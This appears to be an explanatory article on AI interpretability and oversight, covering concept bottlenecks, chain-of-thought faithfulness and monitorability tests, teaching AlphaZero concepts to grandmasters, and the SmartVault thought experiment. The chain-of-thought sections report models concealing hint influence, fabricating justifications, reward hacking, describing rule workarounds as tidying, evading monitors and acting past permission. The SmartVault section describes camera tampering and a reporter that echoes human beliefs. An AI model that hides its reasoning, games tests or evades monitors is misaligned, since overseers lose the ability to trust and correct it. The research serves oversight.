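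Madsen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. They trained models with and without the concept module across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. The module added a small penalty that stayed roughly fixed as the models grew, while measures of interpretability improved, including how accurately the models predicted concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs produced all these figures itself, and differences in data and training could also affect the comparison with other companies' models, so it doesn't isolate the module's effect.

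The small loss in performance is also less surprising because the model can still pass any information through the unnamed features in its unknown part. A stricter test would remove the unknown part and the correction from models of several sizes and measure how much worse their predictions become. If predictions worsened more in larger models, the named concepts would be covering less of what those models have learned.

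Gao and colleagues found that making a weight-sparse model wider, while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, made it both more capable and easier to interpret. For a fixed size, making the model sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute would be prohibitive for the largest models, even if that multiple didn't grow with model size.

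These models have drawbacks besides the computation they require. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a perfectly sparse circuit could be too large for a person to follow. For a concept bottleneck, the difficulty is finding the concepts. Steerling-8B's concepts come from tags on existing documents, so an idea nobody has written about would have to go into the unknown part or leak into a concept with a familiar name. Such an ontology mismatch, where a model's basic concepts differ from people's, could make a bottleneck least informative about the knowledge people lack.

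## Written reasoning as a record of how a model thinks

A language model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out before answering. Like a concept bottleneck, it gives people something to read between the question and the answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer or act.

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so it can use the text as working memory. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour. But the text is useful as an explanation only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

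### Steps that a model needs

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 83. It writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 3 = 141, so the answer is 3,901. A model that is weak at arithmetic may need to write down both products before it can add them. A stronger model may have worked out 3,901 before writing anything, and may include the steps only because worked solutions usually have them. Both models write the same text, but researchers can tell them apart by changing 141 to 151 and letting the model continue. A model that relies on its steps should answer 3,911, while a model that already has the answer will probably still write 3,901.

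On harder tasks, a model may have to write out its steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to the early layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculate upper bounds on it for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models. An upper bound can rule out very long hidden computations, but a model may be unable to use all the depth its architecture allows.

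In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 publicly available models on a task where every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through a list of swaps. For example, swapping boxes 1 and 2 turns A B C D into B A C D. When models had to answer without writing steps, even the capable ones did no better than chance (1 in 24) on lists of four or more swaps.

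Xin then replaced one of the model's written states with a wrong one, as in the example with 151. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the mistake into their answer 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, did so 97–100% of the time. Small models often failed because they couldn't track the boxes. But among the models that could, larger ones still relied more on the text when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct.

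This is good evidence that larger models don't ignore steps they need. But larger models can more often do without the steps when there are only two swaps. Accuracy without written steps then rose from 9% in the smallest ordinary Qwen3 chat model to 58% in the largest. This may explain why Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Xin discusses, found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on many everyday tasks. The larger models could probably do more of those tasks without it.

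### Testing with hints

A model's reasoning is faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers usually ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a random option that the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, it scores 25%, because the other 60 questions don't count.

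In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported faithfulness scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, averaged over six types of hint. They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up reasons for the wrong answer (Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026). Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

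Young repeated the test on 12 publicly available reasoning models, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would miss most of them. The exact scores are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

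A hint can also influence reasoning without appearing in it. The model might pay more attention to facts that favour the hinted answer, and then choose that answer because of them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. It reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting a model's reasoning from different points to find where the hint changes the answer. This could distinguish one bad argument from a small bias that builds up over many sentences. In either case, a monitor that saw only the reasoning would miss the hint's influence.

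Hint tests also leave out much of what makes written reasoning valuable. Most use fairly simple questions, and a model needs very little computation to copy a suggested answer. A low score shows that the model often doesn't mention what influenced its answer, but it doesn't show that the model could hide a long plan it had to write down.

### Useful but fragile

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argued that written reasoning is valuable even though it is incomplete. Models that exploited flaws in their tests had often first written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Reasoning can also help to explain an action afterwards. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, its reasoning may help to show whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed,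 which may not be clear from its actions alone.

A model may need to reason in writing to complete a task, or it may only tend to do so. If it could misbehave without writing anything, harmless written reasoning is only weak evidence that it is safe. The evidence is stronger if the model needs to write its reasoning down, although it might still write only the harmless part.

Korbak and colleagues also describe several developments that could make reasoning less informative.

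- More reinforcement learning. If training rewards only correct answers, nothing requires the reasoning to stay in plain English.
- Rewards for the reasoning itself. A model that earns more for harmless-looking text may learn to write such text without behaving any better.
- Rewards for answers that look good. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other.
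- New architectures. A model that can compute for longer before writing a word may not need to write its reasoning down.

Developers can avoid directly rewarding the reasoning by hiding it from the automated graders used in training, as OpenAI says it does. Korbak and colleagues also recommend measuring how informative the reasoning is during training, publishing the results, and considering a return to an earlier version of the model if the measurements get worse. They make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but developers might then want to train it to look respectable. They also accept that grading the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify making the reasoning somewhat less informative.

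Some training may make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The stage uses no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tried it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, for instance through training to keep it short, and monitors did better on all three. However, reasoning can predict an output well without revealing every reason for it, so the method may not solve the problem that hint tests expose.

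### Measuring what a monitor can find out

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests in December 2025 to measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, influenced the answer |
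| Process | Which steps the model took, for example which theorem it used in a proof |
| Outcome | Whether the output has some property, such as code that cheats on its tests |

The monitor sees the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. Its score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears).

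A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets and the code for the score.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor in these tests, and monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than those given only the model's actions. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match a larger one reasoning briefly, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, which gives companies that handle millions of requests a financial reason to prefer the larger one.

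Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the increase or said how many transcripts the comparison included. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots, so repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would be useful.

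### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests from December 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning was less informative at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

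Length doesn't explain all of the difference between Astra and Sol. When OpenAI added information to a set of health questions that shifted Astra's answers, even Astra's longer reasoning justified those answers on grounds that seemed independent of the added information. Yet its final answers acknowledged that information more often than Sol's did. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. Monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only actions, but generally did worse when they saw everything, including the reasoning.

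Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model is better at this in some tests.

OpenAI released Astra largely because it judged the model to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But if Astra is harder to monitor, some of the reduction could come from missed cases. Missed cases are less likely to explain the whole difference, because the serious flags mostly concern visible actions, such as deleting data without permission.

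Astra's reasoning can still help explain its actions. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked for permission before going beyond its instructions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had identified the replies as automated, though its actions alone could have looked like a misunderstanding.

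### Fewer written steps

Astra can do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. This supports an unusual form of the capability objection. People may understand every word of a model's written reasoning and still learn little, because a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

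The decline also doesn't seem to come from one mistake that OpenAI could easily correct. The company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict ordinary text better can do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so developers can't avoid this effect of better prediction without giving up some general ability.

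Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can also give a model more control over its reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated poor control as reassuring. Astra has much more control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Инк reports that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors.

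Architecture could speed up the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps before it writes a word. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety researchers Fortune spoke to worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. By December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had concluded from the institute's own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

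These findings are compatible with Xin's, because a larger model may need written steps for fewer tasks but still follow them closely when it does need them. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitors should still be able to read the reasoning when a task is hard enough to require it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the most dangerous actions are that hard. Korbak and colleagues think many are, since actions such as copying a model's weights out of a company unnoticed take a lot of planning. But they expect some harmful actions to need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

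Developers can see when a model has written very little. They could then require longer reasoning, restrict what the model may do, or look for unwritten thoughts in its activations, as researchers have done with NLAs. It is harder to notice when a long, plausible argument leaves out the real reason. Xin could test whether models relied on their steps because the correct state after every swap was known. For a problem that only the model can solve, researchers could still change a step and see whether the answer changes, but they might not know what the new answer should be.

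## Teaching grandmasters chess concepts found in AlphaZero

Labels, helper models and written reasoning all describe a model in concepts that people already have. Researchers can also try to teach people new concepts. Chess is a good place to try this, because the best programs play far better than any person and top players are used to learning from them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives a fuller account of the method and its limits.

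### From two lines of play to a concept

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations, using the network to evaluate them. The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero selects and others that it rejects.

Schut and colleagues used this contrast in place of human labels. They recorded the network's activations at each step t of the preferred line (z⁺) and of a worse line (z⁻), and looked for a direction v such that

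v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The preferred line gives activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the worse line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition because 3 is greater than 1 and 4 is greater than 2, but (0, 1) fails because 1 is less than 2. The result is a concept vector like the one for "striped", but finding it didn't require anyone to think of the concept first.

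The researchers first tested the method on concepts that chess players already know, using labelled positions. On positions they had not used to find a concept's vector, the condition held at least 95% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, about 90–92% for strategic themes, and 73–77% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. As few as ten examples were often enough for the simplest concepts. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations slightly along the vector for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so these vectors affected its choice of move.

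To find new concepts, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from varied openings. They compared two versions from late in its training, both stronger than any person, and kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions chose different moves and the stronger one gave those moves meaningfully different ratings. They then searched for a concept in each position.

### Choosing what to teach

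A vector found in a single position may fit only that position, or may represent something club players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters.

The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest to choose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because copying a stronger player might help whatever the positions. The student that saw examples of the concept learned faster and improved more.

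Schut reports that this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. She links this to choosing a student that did not yet know the concept, so the figure doesn't show how many concepts were hard to teach.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's, and found the main directions in the network's activations for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from either set of directions:

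novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty stayed positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1% of concepts.

This is a fairly weak test of whether a concept is new to people. A concept that appears in both sets of games can pass if AlphaZero's games represent it slightly better, and the vectors came from those games to begin with. Schut accepts that a newly discovered concept may be closely related to known ones, and that judging its novelty is partly subjective.

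### Four grandmasters

All four players had been world champions in some form of the game, such as blitz or women's classical chess. Each went through three phases.

1. Solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. See the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in each of those puzzles.
3. Solve the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

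| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 | 1 of 16 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

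Schut gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Every change is a whole number and the changes add up to 11, so with eight rises and two falls the standard error can't be much below 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is decent evidence of an improvement, though weaker than the published figure implies. The results for individual players are much less certain, and player 4's one extra puzzle could easily be luck.

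### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one of the first puzzles, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6.

White loses nothing by this, though it looks like a waste of time. Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that in AlphaZero's version Black's pawn is on h6. That pawn weakens the defence of Black's king and gives White a target. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and noted that it also makes one of Black's main plans less attractive.

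Human players already use bishops to provoke weak pawn moves. It is more surprising that, a few moves later in one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and then continues to develop. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prevents an active knight move by Black and prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmasters solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. One of the moves they found uses a bishop to force a rook into a passive position before White starts to play on the other side of the board.

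Schut describes the plans in these positions as improving the placement of a player's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, but she admits that it may not be clear why they form a single concept. She also looked for human-labelled concepts that tend to appear in the same positions as AlphaZero's concept, and found the strongest links to "space" (how much of the board a player controls) and "recapture". These give a rough idea of the concept, much as "cosiness" and "warmth" give a rough idea of the Dutch word *gezellig*.

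### What the players may have learned

The players may have improved without learning any of the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis of a dozen puzzles, they may have begun to look for the kind of move a chess program would choose. To rule this out, Schut and colleagues could have included puzzles on concepts the players had not studied. They made a similar comparison for the student networks, by training some on random positions, but not for the grandmasters.

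Schut acknowledges this limitation. She doubts that general learning explains much of the improvement, because top players already work extensively with chess programs. She also argues that such learning would be useful anyway. It might well be useful for chess, but it would be much weaker evidence that researchers can find a particular concept inside a model and teach it to people.

The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it enough to use it.

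*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, calls the human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn something from a superhuman model's internals that nobody had put into words. It can't show how much of the model's knowledge experts could learn, because the researchers had already removed concepts that another network couldn't learn. That network shared AlphaZero's design, so it may have learned easily from examples that would mean little to a person.

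Results in chess are also unusually easy to check, because the rules determine who has won and AlphaZero's record gives people good reason to treat its moves as correct. There is no comparable standard for checking a language model's legal advice or research proposals. People who learned to agree with the model more often might have learned a better concept or just adopted its mistakes.

### New words for machine concepts

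The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they were learning, which makes those concepts hard to discuss or teach to anyone else. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts, as well as words that convey human concepts precisely to machines.

They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume too much. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that correlated well with the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron". If the researchers had given its concept a new name, such as sentiment_M, people would have been more likely to ask how it differed from sentiment as they understood it. A short name is also easier to combine with other words, as "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat".

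The simplest objection is that people can describe anything with enough existing words. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but point out that conversation would be slow if people had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". Others expect machine concepts to become more like human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but will probably widen once models surpass it. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute about whether capable minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

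To show that new words can work, the researchers added three to a language model's vocabulary. They trained an embedding for each word (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) on preference data, which records which of two responses better fits the intended meaning. They left the model's existing weights unchanged. They could then use the new words in ordinary prompts.

| New word | What it stands for | Use |
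|---|---|---|
| length_H | A human constraint on the length of a response | Controlling how long responses are |
| diverse_H | A human idea of variety | Getting more varied responses |
| good_M | The model's own idea of a good response | Finding out which responses the model considers good |

Only good_M conveys a machine concept to people. A user could ask for good_M answers to several questions and try to work out what the answers have in common. But preference data can mix concepts, just as labelled pictures can. If the model tends to rate long answers higher, good_M may partly mean "long". A user would have to compare answers of similar length to find out.

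Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a new word is most useful for a concept just beyond what its users already know. This is one reason they consider world-class players well suited to learn from AlphaZero. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would help grandmasters talk about it, but they would still need to study examples.

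### A model that teaches its user

Each grandmaster saw a fixed set of puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis and couldn't ask why a more natural move was worse. In their proposal for models that explain themselves in conversation, Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk and teach. It would detect, for example, that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positional play. It could then introduce a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", and choose puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone.

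This might have helped the players who considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. A tutor could have asked why they rejected it and shown them a position in which their objection failed.

A conversation may also leave out important parts of how a model works, so Kim and colleagues think studying its internals directly may be better for high-stakes uses such as checking for deception. A good teacher leaves things out because a student can't learn everything at once, but an auditor needs to know what the model left out. A model that tailors its explanations to the listener is also in a good position to hide something.

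Teaching by conversation is also hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two people may get different lessons from the same model, and researchers can't easily repeat either one. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing human users with language models in some tests, and asking the tutor for a written summary that others can check. They still want to measure whether people get better at a real task. In chess, players could solve new puzzles without the tutor, as the grandmasters did, preferably along with puzzles on concepts they weren't taught, for comparison.

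### New concepts and alien concepts

A concept can be new to people but still understandable. The bishop's detour to g5 surprised a world-class player, but the player could explain it in ordinary chess terms once the analysis was available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine concept alien if it can't be translated into human concepts at all. Alien concepts would be an extreme form of ontology mismatch, because no amount of teaching would make them understandable.

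In the AlphaZero study, Schut defines a concept as knowledge that someone can teach to another AI system or a person, who can then use it on an unfamiliar task. An alien concept, one that only AIs could learn, would meet this definition, but the study was not designed to find such concepts, and it tested people on very few of the concepts that passed its filters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few alien concepts matter to how models behave. One argument for this is that networks generalise to unfamiliar data by learning regularities in their training data, and those regularities come from a world that people also study. This gives some reason to expect networks and people to share concepts, but a regularity with a compact description for a computer can still be too complicated for a person to hold in mind.

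To test the conjecture, researchers would need to choose concepts by how much they affect a model's behaviour, without first removing the ones that seem hard to teach. They could then try to teach a random sample of these concepts to experts and include a control group. Counting the concepts learned wouldn't be enough. If the experts learned 90 out of 100, but the other ten accounted for half of the model's important decisions, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

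The strongest evidence that a concept is alien would be that it clearly changes a model's behaviour and other networks learn it easily, but experts can't learn it despite long and varied teaching. Even then, a better teacher might succeed. Showing that a concept isn't alien is much easier, because it takes only one person who learns to use it.

A poor match with familiar concepts is weaker evidence that a network has learned new ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations. However, the deeper layers may combine familiar concepts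 in ways that are harder to detect, or discard information that the network no longer needs to choose a move. They may also contain new concepts that a grandmaster could learn, which would be alien only in the sense of being unfamiliar.

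## When the model knows more than its readers: the SmartVault thought experiment

Players who learn from AlphaZero can at least check its advice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about a vault to examine a harder case, in which a model has important information and people can't tell whether they are getting the right answer about it.

### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

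The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so they leave this to an AI. The AI uses a model called the predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from its view so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

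Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond. The resulting videos would look equally good, so the search wouldn't rank protecting the diamond above tampering with the camera. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat those too, and they don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

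If the predictor can predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, it must in some sense have inferred that the tampering happens. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model uses but doesn't output. To extract this knowledge, researchers could train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Activation oracles have much the same design.

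Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep the questions simple. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a room. The reporter doesn't have to explain how a theft would work, because a "no" is enough to reject the plan.

### Two reporters with the same score

Researchers can train the reporter only on videos for which they know the right answer. For example, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

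- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the world and translates it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the predictor represents the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions fits. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and applies a copy of the person's reasoning to them.

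Now suppose people label 1,000 training videos and get every label right. The researchers then use the reporter on 100 new videos. The diamond appears safe in all of them, but in half, a thief has taken it and left a perfect picture of it in front of the camera.

| Videos | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 training videos | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 100 training videos with a visible theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
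| 50 new videos | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 50 new videos with a hidden theft | Stolen | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters get all 1,000 training videos right. On the 100 new videos, the direct translator is right every time, while the human simulator is right 50 times and misses every theft. People couldn't discover these errors by labelling the new videos themselves, because they would label all of them "safe".

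Even a few wrong labels would make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the thief had fooled people in 5 of the 1,000 training videos, the human simulator would still match every label, because it would copy the mistakes, while the direct translator would match only 995.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator anyway. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so translating the result may be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that this must happen, and they look for training methods that would make this outcome more certain.

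### Better labels and their limits

They do this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's first counterexample is the human simulator, and the builder responds by improving the labels.

The builder first proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this video wrong. But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100. That reporter would catch every trick a person could invent, but would still miss an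 attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as an unfamiliar way to corrupt a computer's memory.

The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues assume that these assistants are honest. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. For instance, a network might predict how proteins fold long before there is enough computation to train one that explains why. The AI running the vault could therefore use science that people couldn't learn from assistants trained with a similar amount of computation. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people would miss any tampering that depends on that science.

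Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, without doing the science themselves. This proposal, imitative generalization, uses training to search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. If it works, people end up with a model that predicts as well as the AI's. But that model may no longer include familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People could then predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room, so they could label only the video itself.

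### Ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues call this last problem an ontology mismatch. In the simplest version, people describe the world in terms of solid objects and the AI represents it in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues think such a clean difference is unlikely and would be relatively easy to translate. An AI might also predict events using principles about whole societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal structure isn't a more or less detailed version of human concepts and may not look like concepts at all.

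Translation may be possible even when a model's concepts don't match ours. Unlike an alien concept, "the diamond is in the room" should have some counterpart in any model that predicts the vault accurately. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our universe. Discovering the universe's rules by experiment might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to everyday objects.

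That would still leave the problem of training a reporter to use the right correspondence. People could label some examples, but both the direct translator and the human simulator would fit them. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this part of the problem made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### The capability objection

The thought experiment makes it possible to state the capability objection more exactly. It has four premises.

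1. Models will know facts that matter to people and that people can't check at a price they are willing to pay.
2. People can test an interpretability method only on cases they can check.
3. On those cases, a method that reports what people would believe can do just as well as one that reports what the model knows.
4. People have no other reliable way to make sure they get the method that reports what the model knows.

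If all four are true, good results on cases people can check don't show that a method will work on cases they can't. Concluding that the method will fail requires another premise, such as that models' concepts move further from human ones as models improve. It would then become harder to translate what a model knows, but no harder to imitate human beliefs. The objection doesn't need the separate premise that a model aims to mislead its readers, because ordinary training on correct labels can produce a human simulator.

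### What people can check

For the first premise to be true, a model must know more than people do, and the facts it knows must be hard to check. AlphaZero meets only the first condition. Some facts will meet both if people rely on AI systems to carry out plans too complicated for anyone to follow. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

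People could avoid the problem for a time by using only weaker AI systems on tasks that people can break into checkable steps. Those systems might then help find a more lasting solution. Christiano and colleagues mention this as one of two common reasons for optimism; the other is that honest reporting will turn out to be easy. The plan depends on developers not using more capable systems that select plans nobody can follow, even if those systems work better.

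Christiano and colleagues also want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it, because developers might not use one that takes much more. If developers were willing to use ten times as much computation, AI assistants could teach people far more, and some of the counterexamples might disappear. But readable models can take much more computation than that, as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers did.

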